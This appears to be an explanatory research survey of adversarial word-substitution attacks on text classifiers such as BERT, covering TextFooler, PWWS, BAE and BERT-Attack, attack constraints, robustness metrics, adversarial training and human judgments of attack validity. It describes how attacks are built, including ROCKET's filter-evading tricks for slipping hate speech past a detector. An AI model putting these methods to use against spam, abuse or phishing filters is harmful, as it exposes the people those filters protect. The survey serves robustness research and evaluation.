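# How attack constraints and adaptive attacks change the measured robustness of text models

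## How text attacks work and how robustness is scored

The adversarial robustness of a text model is its ability to keep giving right answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually measure it by running an attack, a program that takes texts the model handles correctly and searches for small rewordings that the model gets wrong. The model's robustness score is its accuracy after the attack. The score matters most for systems that people have a motive to get around, such as spam filters and fake-news detectors. It depends heavily on the attack, and is usually lower when the program is allowed to change more words or search for longer.

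Most of this research concerns text classifiers, which assign a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label a film review as positive or negative, or a news item as world, sports, business or science. It computes a probability for each class and chooses the class with the highest. Many of the experiments use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Google trained BERT to fill in missing words in a very large body of text, and researchers then train it a little further on labeled examples for a specific task.

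The first layer of a neural text classifier turns each word into an embedding, a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. But words with similar contexts needn't be synonyms. "Fast" and "slow" appear in the same kinds of sentence, so ordinary embeddings place them close together. In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) describe the standard remedy, counter-fitted embeddings, which a further processing step has adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. A word's nearest neighbors then make a usable list of substitutes.

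An adversarial example is an altered input that the model gets wrong, even though it classified the original correctly and the right answer has not changed. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a BERT classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability. Changing "perfect" to "spotless" makes it label the review negative with 100% probability.

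### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues built TextAttack, a software library, around the observation that published attacks mostly recombine the same four components. The first is a goal, which defines success. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong label (with only two classes, the two are equivalent). The second is a transformation, which generates altered texts, for instance by replacing a word with a neighbor in embedding space or a thesaurus synonym, or by introducing a typo. The third is a set of constraints, which rule out some of the altered texts. A constraint may require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, or the new sentence to be similar enough to the original. The fourth is a search method, which determines which words to alter first and which alterations to keep.

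Morris and colleagues sorted 16 published attacks this way and found that a new attack often adds only one or two new pieces to old ones. Dividing attacks into parts lets researchers measure a constraint's effect by changing it and leaving the rest of the attack alone. It also separates two factors that a single robustness score combines. The transformation and constraints determine which altered texts count, and the search method determines how many of those texts the attack tests.

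### TextFooler on a five-word review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which became a standard baseline. It is a score-based attack, meaning that it has access to the model's class probabilities, but not to its parameters or training data.

It begins by finding out which words matter. It queries the model with the full review and then with each word deleted in turn: "performance by the actor", "Perfect by the actor" and so on. A word's importance is the fall in the probability of the right class when that word goes missing:

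$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

Here $X$ is the review, $X_{\setminus w}$ is the review without the word $w$, and $F_Y$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class $Y$. If deleting $w$ changes the predicted label, the formula also adds the rise in the new class's probability. TextFooler sorts the words by importance and drops stop words, which are common function words such as "by" and "the". That leaves three words, and "perfect" presumably ranks first because it is the only one that expresses praise.

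To replace "perfect", TextFooler collects up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbors in a counter-fitted embedding, discards those whose similarity falls below a threshold, and keeps only words with the same part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the review and compares the new text with the previous one using a sentence encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. It discards texts that are too dissimilar and queries the classifier with the rest.

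If some candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Here, "spotless" flips the label. If no candidate had flipped it, TextFooler would have kept the one that most lowered the probability of the correct class and gone on to the next word with that substitution in place. The attack fails if no words are left to try and the label hasn't flipped.

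For many reviews, TextFooler has to replace several words to change the model's classification. In one example from Jin and colleagues, it flipped a recurrent network's classification of "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality" by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully". On a set of movie reviews averaging 20 words, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 16.7% of the words, or about three per review, and made 166 queries on average.

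In TextAttack's version of TextFooler, the sentence encoder compares a window of 15 words, and the program skips this comparison for shorter texts. For a five-word review, the only safeguards are therefore the word-similarity threshold and the part-of-speech check.

### Four attacks and their thresholds

Three other attacks appear again and again alongside TextFooler, and they differ from it mainly in where they get their substitutes.

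*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced the PWWS attack. PWWS looks up synonyms in WordNet, a lexical database of English, and may also swap a named entity, such as a place, for another of the same type. For each word, it finds the substitute that most lowers the probability of the correct class. It then ranks the words by the size of that drop, weighted by how much the model's output depends on the original word.

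BERT-Attack and BAE use BERT to suggest substitute words, since BERT was originally trained to predict words from context. BAE (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and takes BERT's top predictions for the gap. These predictions can change the meaning of the text. In the paper's own example, if the last word of "the food was good" is hidden, BERT may well predict "bad", which fits the grammar and context but reverses the sentiment. BAE relies on a sentence encoder to catch such cases. BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the word visible when it collects BERT's predictions, because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would be just as good a guess. It also uses a synonym dictionary to remove antonyms, but only for sentiment tasks.

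*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists the substitution sets and thresholds of all four attacks. The similarities in the table are cosine similarities.

| Attack | Source of the substitution set | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Limit on words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest neighbors in counter-fitted embeddings | 0.5 | 0.878 | none |
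| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none | none | none |
| BERT-Attack | 48 proposals from BERT | none | 0.2 | 40% |
| BAE | 50 proposals from BERT | none | 0.936 | none |

These are the settings in TextAttack's code, and they don't all match the original papers. Jin and colleagues report a word-similarity threshold of 0.7 for TextFooler, but TextAttack's developers found 0.5 in the released code. The 0.878 comes from a bug in that code, which was supposed to convert the angle between two sentence vectors into a similarity score but didn't divide the angle by π. A nominal threshold of 0.5 therefore permits any angle up to 0.5 radians, whose cosine is 0.878. BAE reused TextFooler's code, so TextAttack corrects for the missing π there too, which turns the BAE paper's 0.8 into 0.936. Anyone comparing two published results for "TextFooler" or "BAE" should check which version produced them.

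### Four numbers for scoring an attack

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of defenses, uses four measures that have become more or less standard. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly after the attack has tried each one. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example that passes all its constraints. Query count is the average number of times the attack obtained an output from the model.

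The first three are tied together. Attacks skip inputs that the model already gets wrong, so

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

In the benchmark, BERT has a clean accuracy of 94.5% on AG News, a collection of short news items in four categories, and TextFooler succeeds on 79.6% of the inputs it attacks. Multiplying 94.5% by the 20.4% of attacks that fail gives an accuracy under attack of 19.3%, slightly above the reported 19.1%. The two differ because Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the full test set and the other figures on a random sample of 1,000 texts, where clean accuracy must have been nearer 93.6%.

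Attack success rate on its own can mislead when two models differ in clean accuracy. Suppose one model has 60% clean accuracy and loses half its correct answers under attack, while another has 90% and loses 60% of them. The first model has the better (lower) attack success rate, but its accuracy under attack is 30%, compared with 36% for the second. If a paper reports only success rates, readers can't tell which model is more accurate under attack.

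Query count measures how much effort an attack takes. Against BERT, TextFooler needed 357 queries per text on AG News but 1,134 on IMDB, a set of film reviews about five times as long. A defense that doubles the query count without changing accuracy under attack only slows the attack.

### Why one attack gives only an upper bound

What people want to know when they ask whether a model is robust is how it does in the worst case. Let $S(x)$ be the set of all texts that count as allowed alterations of an input $x$, including $x$ itself. The model is robust on $x$ if it classifies every member of $S(x)$ correctly, and its true robust accuracy over $N$ test inputs is

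$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x') = y_i\right],$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's label, $y_i$ is the right one, and the bracketed term is 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. A single wrong answer anywhere in $S(x_i)$ brings the minimum to 0.

No practical attack checks all of $S(x)$. The five-word review has three replaceable words with up to 50 substitutes each, so $S(x)$ can contain as many as 51³ = 132,651 texts, counting the option of leaving a word unchanged. TextFooler tests at most 150 of them because it settles one word before moving to the next. With 20 replaceable words, the total can reach about 10³⁴. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that input, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example among the texts it never tried. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, as long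 as the attack stays inside $S(x)$.

The bound can be very loose. Ren and colleagues attacked a convolutional film-review classifier, which had a clean accuracy of 86.55%, with several search methods that all drew on WordNet. Choosing words and synonyms at random reduced its accuracy to 45.36%. Going through the words in order and picking the most damaging synonym for each reduced it to 10.00%, and starting with the most influential words reduced it to 9.64%. PWWS reduced it to 5.50%, although its named-entity swaps may account for some of that last drop. In a similar test, Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's importance ranking with a random choice of words, while changing the same proportion of words. BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on movie reviews, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

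If an input counts as lost when any one of several attacks succeeds, adding attacks either lowers the robustness score, bringing it closer to the true value, or leaves it unchanged. A guaranteed lower bound on robustness requires a different kind of method, certified defense, which proves that no allowed substitution changes the label.

Robust accuracy depends on how $S(x)$ is defined. If any word may replace any other, an attack can turn a positive review into a negative one, and every classifier has a robust accuracy near zero, including a perfect one. If nothing may change, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy. Published attacks fall between these extremes, but their constraints differ widely. Hauser and colleagues ran BERT-Attack and BAE against the same BERT model on Yelp reviews. Both attacks take their substitutes from BERT, but BERT-Attack accepts a sentence similarity of 0.2, while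 BAE requires 0.936. BERT-Attack succeeded on 93.47% of the reviews and BAE on 31.50%. Each success rate is a lower bound on the share of attacked reviews that the model would misclassify after some change the attack allows. Because the two attacks allow different changes, neither rate is a fixed property of the model.

The bound also fails when $S(x)$ is looser than the set of changes that should count. Suppose only changes that preserve meaning should count, but the attack's constraints allow it to replace "good" with "bad". The model correctly changes its label, the attack counts as a success, and the score drops below the model's true robustness to meaning-preserving changes. This is a real concern because Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks they analyzed fail to preserve meaning.

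### Training on shifted embeddings

The most direct defense is adversarial training, which trains the model on altered inputs as well as ordinary ones. However, running TextFooler on every training text is slow and finds only a tiny fraction of the possible alterations. Embedding-space adversarial training avoids the search over words by leaving the text unchanged and shifting the word vectors in the direction that most increases the model's error.

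Li and colleagues write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\right].$$

$X$ is the table of embeddings for the words of a text $x$, $\delta$ is a shift of the same shape, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right label $y$. The inner maximum is the loss under the worst shift, meaning the one no longer than $\epsilon$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is over the model's parameters $\theta$, which training adjusts to make the average of this worst-case loss over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ as low as possible.

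Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the training program approaches it by small steps. One step is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right), \qquad g = \nabla_\delta\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big).$$

The gradient $g$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Dividing $g$ by its length keeps only the direction, $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and $\Pi$ shrinks the result to length $\epsilon$ if it is longer. As a two-dimensional example, suppose $\delta_t$ is (0, 0) and $g$ is (3, 4), which has length 5. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the shift becomes (0.06, 0.08), which has length 0.1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.05, $\Pi$ halves the shift to (0.03, 0.04). After one or more such steps, the program updates the model's parameters to reduce the loss at the shifted point.

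The method goes back to Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), who took a single step of length $\epsilon$ in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. They first had to rescale the embeddings to a standard size, because otherwise the model could make the shift negligible by learning very large vectors. They also explain that random noise is a poor replacement for the gradient because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one that raises the loss and so barely affects the loss.

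A shifted vector usually corresponds to no word, because a vocabulary is a finite set of points scattered through a space of hundreds of dimensions. A short step from the vector for "perfect" in the direction of the gradient will almost certainly land between words, where there is nothing an attacker could type. A gradient step also shifts many words slightly across the whole text, whereas TextFooler replaces about three words in twenty and leaves the others unchanged. A small $\epsilon$ may not even reach the nearest synonym.

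Miyato and colleagues wrote that they no longer intended their method as a defense, because the shifted embedding maps to no word and an adversary presumably can't access the embedding layer. They proposed it only as regularization, to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. *FreeLB* (2019), a later version of the same idea, also aimed to improve performance on ordinary text rather than security. The case for treating such training as a defense came from later experiments, in which the trained models held up better against word substitution.

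## What counts as a valid change to a text

An attacker can alter a photograph in a way that nobody sees. The file stores a few numbers for the color of every pixel, and shifting them all slightly gives a picture that looks the same as the original even side by side, although a classifier may label it differently. Nobody has to ask whether the right answer has changed, because people who can't tell two pictures apart will give them the same label. Text has no real counterpart to this. The smallest possible change is one character, and a reader who compares the two versions can find it. (Lookalike letters from other alphabets and characters of zero width come close to being exceptions, but a program can clean up most of them before the classifier gets the text.)

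Researchers still use the word "imperceptible" for changes to text, but they have broadened its meaning. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) distinguishes visual imperceptibility, where the altered text looks much like the original, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still treats imperceptibility as a necessary property of an attack. Asking people to judge whether a change is imperceptible is slow and expensive, so researchers use automatic measures instead. Earlier work mostly counted edits, while more recent work estimates how much the meaning has changed.

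Researchers also use limits on how much a text can change to decide the correct label for the altered version. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain how this works for images. If a change is small enough, researchers can assume the altered picture keeps its original label and score the model automatically, without anyone labeling the new picture. In text, replacing one word can reverse the label, so a limit on the number of edits doesn't justify that assumption.

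### Four families of constraint

If no change to a text is invisible, adversarial examples in text need a definition that doesn't depend on invisibility. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) propose that an adversarial example must fool the model and meet a set of constraints, which vary with the attacker's purpose. They sort the constraints into four families and illustrate each with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates the constraint.

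A meaning constraint requires the new text to mean the same as the original. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" in "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" violates it. So does one of TextFooler's outputs, which changed a film's "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

A grammar constraint limits the grammatical errors a change may introduce. "Shall I compares thee to a summer's day?" breaks it, although the meaning is still clear. Someone who wants to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker has to respect this constraint.

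An overlap constraint limits how much the characters of the new text may differ from those of the original. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. "Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day?" is too far from "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Overlap is easy to compute exactly, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since turning "summer" into "winter" takes only four replacements.

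A non-suspicion constraint requires the text to look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and keeps the meaning of Shakespeare's line, but it mixes the English of different centuries ("gonna" is not on record before 1806). This constraint depends on the setting more than the others do. A sentence that seems normal in a kindergartner's homework may look strange in an academic paper.

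Published attacks aim to meet different combinations of the four constraints. According to Morris and colleagues, synonym attacks are meant to meet all four, while attacks that misspell words drop the grammar constraint and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences drop the overlap constraint.

### Same label, same meaning, natural

An altered text is label-preserving if people still give it the original's label, meaning-preserving if they judge that it says the same thing, and natural if readers don't suspect that a machine has changed it. Researchers often conflate these properties and use "valid" to mean different things. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, call a text valid if people give it the original's label, while Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, call it valid if it still conveys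 the attacker's harmful message.

A test of accuracy strictly requires only that a change to the text preserve the correct label. Attacks check for similar meaning because texts that mean the same usually have the same label. Morris and colleagues give an exception in which the task is to sort passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but may change the correct label. If it does, a classifier that switches its answer is correct, yet an attack with a perfect meaning check would count the switch as a success.

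A change can preserve the label without preserving the meaning. If "Perfect performance by the actor" becomes "Decent performance by the actor", the review still reads naturally and is still positive, but the praise is fainter. A classifier that now calls it negative has made a real mistake, which an evaluation with a strict meaning constraint would miss because it would exclude the change. Whether a change preserves the label also depends on the classes. If the task were to predict a rating from one to five stars, the same change might lower the correct answer from five to three.

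A misspelled insult such as "foo1ish" preserves both label and meaning, because readers easily recognize the word. It is less clear whether the misspelling is natural. A few misspellings may pass for ordinary typos, but a digit in the middle of a word suggests that someone is trying to dodge a filter. The usual way to judge naturalness is to ask readers whether a computer altered the text, which doesn't capture their suspicion that a person did.

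An awkwardly worded phishing email is still phishing, so a spam filter that lets it through has made an error. But the odd wording may put the recipient off, and the attacker may then gain nothing. Whether to count the error depends on whether the score is meant to measure the filter's mistakes or the harm they cause.

### Whether attackers need to be subtle

Gilmer and colleagues argue that security researchers should decide which changes count as valid by starting from a realistic threat. They distinguish five sets of rules for attackers and look for a plausible example of each.

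| Rule | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered in a way that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement |
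| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Getting an advertisement past a spam filter |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Which changes count as valid depends largely on whether the people who see or hear the result are on the attacker's side. Viewers of the pirated boxing match are, and will put up with a cropped picture. Morris and colleagues describe a similar case for text, in which readers of an illegally shared PDF know that someone has altered it and don't mind. In contrast, the attacker has to deceive a homeowner who hears the television advertisement.

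Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that an attacker could threaten only by making indistinguishable changes, and didn't find one. Subtle changes often help an attacker because they make the attack easier to deny and may keep it usable for longer, but an attacker who can't be subtle can still try a cruder attack.

Their argument also raises a problem for the usual robustness score, which assumes that the attacker starts from a given text. A spammer can write a new one from scratch, or keep sending ordinary spam until some gets through. Gilmer and colleagues call the second strategy the test set attack. A defense that lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs makes a system more vulnerable to this attack, even if it raises accuracy under attack.

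Chen and colleagues argue against requiring subtlety in attacks on text specifically. People who post abuse want to get past the filter and still convey the abuse, and they don't care how much else they change. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries above small changes, fluency and correct grammar, which an attacker should sacrifice when they conflict with the first three goals.

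To test this, they built an attack called ROCKET from tricks in real social media posts and other sources, such as putting a space inside a word, swapping letters, or adding irrelevant words at the end. They ran it against a BERT classifier trained on tweets labeled for hate speech, using only the classifier's decisions. ROCKET succeeded on 72.4% of inputs, compared with 66.9% for the best of four word-substitution attacks. The two attacks differed more in how much of the abuse survived, which human annotators scored at 1.98 out of 2 for ROCKET and 0.69 for the other attack.

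ROCKET's changes to tweets were not very realistic. It was set to append the word "peace" 180 times, and the altered tweets differed from the originals by an average Levenshtein distance of 1,083 characters, at a time when Twitter's limit was 280. A language model still scored them as more fluent than the originals. Chen and colleagues suspect that this happened because such models learn from a lot of informal text. A simpler explanation is that after a few dozen repetitions of "peace", the next one is very easy to predict. Either way, an automatic fluency score is a poor test of whether a text looks natural.

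Dyrmishi and colleagues disagree. They argue that when people are the final readers, an adversarial example must preserve the label and seem natural, or it will have a negligible effect on them. Hate speech that no longer reads as hateful does no harm, and readers will distrust a clumsy phishing email. They also cite an altered fake-news item that mentions a "Donald Hobo", which is unlikely to persuade anyone.

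The two sides agree on more than it seems. Chen and colleagues would also reject hate speech that is no longer hateful, since preserving the harmful meaning is one of their top priorities. They also concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent and look natural. The two sides still disagree about text that keeps its message but has visibly been tampered with. I think whether such a change is valid depends on whether readers' suspicion undoes the harm. It largely does for phishing and fake news, which work by being believed. But an insult still hurts when it is misspelled, so Chen and colleagues have the better argument about hate speech.

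The papers differ on which of the four families of constraints (meaning, grammar, overlap and non-suspicion) they apply. Chen and colleagues require a change to preserve only the harmful part of the message's meaning, and treat the other three as secondary. Dyrmishi and colleagues require that the changed text not arouse suspicion and that it keep the same label. They treat grammar and clarity as possible causes of suspicion, and set no limit on overlap. Gilmer and colleagues drop the requirement that changes be invisible, as well as the limits on the size of changes used as a proxy for it. They choose the other constraints according to the threat.

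Besides testing security, researchers use adversarial examples as training data or to find out how a model copes with varied wording. Chen and colleagues agree that quality matters more for these purposes. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argues nearly the opposite, that visible errors are acceptable only when the aim is to strengthen the model, because readers and grammar checkers would catch them in a real attack. That holds for a system that corrects spelling before it classifies, but it is weak as a general claim about attackers, since spammers have long misspelled the words that give them away.

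### Degrees of suspicion

Morris and colleagues tested for suspicion by asking judges whether a sentence was real or computer-altered. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) instead use a five-point scale, from "very confident" that a human wrote the sentence unaided to "very confident" that a computer altered it. Judges see each sentence without its original. Tonni and colleagues grant that abusive text does not have to be subtle, but point to fake reviews and phishing emails as cases where readers' impressions matter.

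A scale can separate a review that begins "gaced with the kind of social texture", which may just contain a typo, from TextFooler's version, "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike". It also shows how much a yes-or-no figure depends on the cutoff. If only the top two scores count as suspicious, 27% of the adversarial texts qualify, but if every score except the lowest counts, 71% do. Genuine text can also seem suspicious. In the data from Morris and colleagues, five of ten judges thought that a computer had altered a real sentence about a "formula family tearjerker".

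The ratings had almost no correlation (−0.14 to 0.02) with eleven automatic measures of similarity between the altered text and the original. Requiring an attack to stay closer to the original by these measures therefore won't reliably make its output less suspicious. Tonni and colleagues instead trained a model to predict the ratings and had TextFooler reject any candidate with a predicted score above 2.5. The predictions correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.515), but judges preferred the new version in 18 of 23 pairs. The predictor had scored TextFooler badly on these texts, so the gain on typical texts is probably smaller.

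The same three researchers then asked what changes when readers can see the original. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness* (2025), judges compare the original and changed texts side by side, with the changed words highlighted, and rate the pair from "very close" to "very different". The researchers call this overall impression adversarial closeness. A changed text can arouse little suspicion but still score badly on closeness, for example if it is a fluent sentence about something else.

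Tonni and colleagues used the ratings to study three kinds of odd substitution in TextFooler's output: changed names ("china", meaning the country, became "porcelain"), words in the wrong grammatical form ("technical" became "technician") and foreign words ("bill" became "lois", French for "laws"). Only changed names had a statistically significant link to worse ratings, and the three together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. With constraints against all three, 247 of 449 texts got better ratings. However, they had picked the 449 texts for their poor earlier ratings and didn't have judges rate the old versions again. Judges often disagree, so some of the texts would probably have scored better the second time without any change.

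The classifier in that experiment guessed a reviewer's gender from the review. Definitions of a valid change based on labels are poorly suited to this task, because the correct label is a fact about the writer and would stay the same even if the whole review were replaced with a different one. Constraints on meaning and closeness are more useful for someone who wants to hide their gender from such a classifier while still getting their opinion across.

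## What people say about published adversarial texts

Researchers who introduce an attack usually say that its output keeps the meaning of the original, but few have tested this with many readers. Dyrmishi and colleagues looked up the human evaluations behind 15 attacks. Three of the attacks had none, and nine had between 2 and 20 judges. The attacks mostly did worse in later studies by other researchers, one of which was much larger.

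### TextFooler's own evaluation

Jin and colleagues had people judge 100 film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a recurrent network and 100 SNLI examples it had altered to fool BERT. Each SNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Two native English speakers did each part of the evaluation. They first labeled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts. The altered text got the same label as its original for 92% of the film reviews and 85% of the SNLI examples. The judges also rated the altered reviews almost as grammatical as the originals (4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22).

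Finally, the raters compared each altered text with its original and judged it similar, ambiguous or dissimilar. Scoring these answers as 1, 0.5 and 0 gives an average of 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for SNLI.

These are good results, but the test was small and fairly lenient. With 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval around 92% runs from about 85% to 96%. Texts can also be "similar" without meaning the same thing, and the average doesn't show how many were ambiguous. A score of 0.91 could come from 91 similar texts and 9 dissimilar ones, or from 82 similar and 18 ambiguous.

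The lower figure for SNLI makes sense because a single word can change whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues give the example of "a kid is running", which follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat. If an attack changes "kid" to "girl", the sentence no longer follows.

### Ratings of single substitutions

Hauser and colleagues adapted a stricter question from an earlier study by Morris and colleagues and asked it about smaller pieces of text. They took 100 pairs of original and substitute words from each of four attacks. Ten workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each pair from 1 to 7 for how far they agreed that swapping the words generally preserves a sentence's meaning. For another 100 substitutions per attack, five workers saw the original and altered versions of a short fragment one above the other, with the changed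 word highlighted.

| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Substitutions in context that averaged above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

A rating of 4 is neutral and 5 means "somewhat agree", so on average the workers disagreed that each of the four attacks preserved the meaning. PWWS does much worse when people see the context, because many of its WordNet synonyms belong to a different sense of the word.

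In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the same sentence. Hauser and colleagues then added a warning with that example and rejected workers who gave strange answers on test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch". The warning was necessary, but it may also have made the remaining workers stricter about near-synonyms.

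### From one word to a whole attack

Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues had to get from single substitutions to complete texts. They call an attack valid if every substitution in it is valid, meaning that its average rating reaches a threshold such as 5. If a share $q$ of substitutions is valid and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change exactly $i$ words, then

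$$P(\text{valid attack}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\,q^i.$$

For TextFooler, $q$ is 0.24, so a one-word attack is valid 24% of the time, a two-word attack 0.24² = 5.8%, and a three-word attack 1.4%. Averaging over the number of words that the attacks actually changed gives a valid share of about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. The estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks are invalid comes from these figures. Most of TextFooler's 4% must come from attacks on one or two words, since longer attacks can add only about one percentage point.

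The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues concede that they are not, but argue that this assumption makes the attacks look better than they are. People are less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each change is fine on its own. Also, every attack except PWWS tries to keep the sentence as similar as possible on its last substitution, so the last change tends to be milder than the earlier ones. Uneven quality lowers the chance that all the changes are valid. If two substitutions are valid 36% and 12% of the time, both are valid only 4.3% of the time, compared with 5.8% if each were valid 24% of the time.

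This second argument has the opposite effect for one-word attacks, whose only substitution is also their last. They may be valid more than 24% of the time, and they count heavily in the total. Good substitutions may also cluster, because some texts consist of words with close synonyms and others don't. If all the valid substitutions fell in the same texts, 24% of attacks would be valid however many words they changed. The share can't be higher than that if substitutions are equally good in long and short attacks, because an attack can't be valid more often than each of its substitutions is. So even if substitutions aren't independent, about three quarters of TextFooler's successes would fail this test.

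The test is demanding. If five workers rate a substitution 6, 6, 6, 5 and 1, it fails because the average is 4.8, even though four of them at least somewhat agree that it preserves the meaning.

### Labels and suspicion

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 378 participants, 136 of them native or bilingual speakers of English. Nine word-substitution attacks had altered film and business reviews of at most 50 words to fool DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Participants first read a mix of altered and unaltered reviews, without the originals of the altered ones. They labeled each review as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they saw altered reviews next to their originals and rated whether the meaning was preserved, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes").

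In a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants correctly labeled 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the originals. The researchers conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But participants also mislabeled 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the mislabeling.

Participants suspected a computer of altering 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals. They suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they called "not clear" and 26% of those they called "very clear". When told how many words had changed, they picked out 52.4% of the changed words.

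| Attack | Correct label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |

The table shows five of the nine attacks (Kuleshov is an early attack without a name of its own, so it goes by its first author's). Kuleshov, PWWS and BERT-Attack had almost the same score for meaning, but people got the label right much more often for Kuleshov. BAE aroused the least suspicion of the five, yet people labeled its output only slightly better than chance. This fits how BAE works, since BERT fills the gap with a word that reads well, whatever the original word was.

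TextFooler's 85.9% is not significantly different from the 88.8% for originals. The survey therefore found no clear sign that TextFooler changes the sentiment of a short review, even though people suspected most of its output.

The averages are a limited guide to ordinary attack output because the researchers sampled texts evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, rather than in the proportions the attacks normally produce. Texts with more changed words seemed more suspicious and preserved less of the original meaning, so ordinary output from an attack that changes few words would probably score better on both. The amount of change had no measurable effect on whether people labeled the texts correctly.

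### Success rates after people discard invalid texts

Researchers can also use readers' judgments to correct an attack's success rate directly. In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) rated whole texts from 1 (completely different meaning) to 5 (identical meaning), with the changed words marked, and then counted only the valid texts as successes. They also had GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, rate the texts.

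| Attack | Original success rate | After people removed invalid texts | After GPT-4 removed invalid texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| Faster Alzantot | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |
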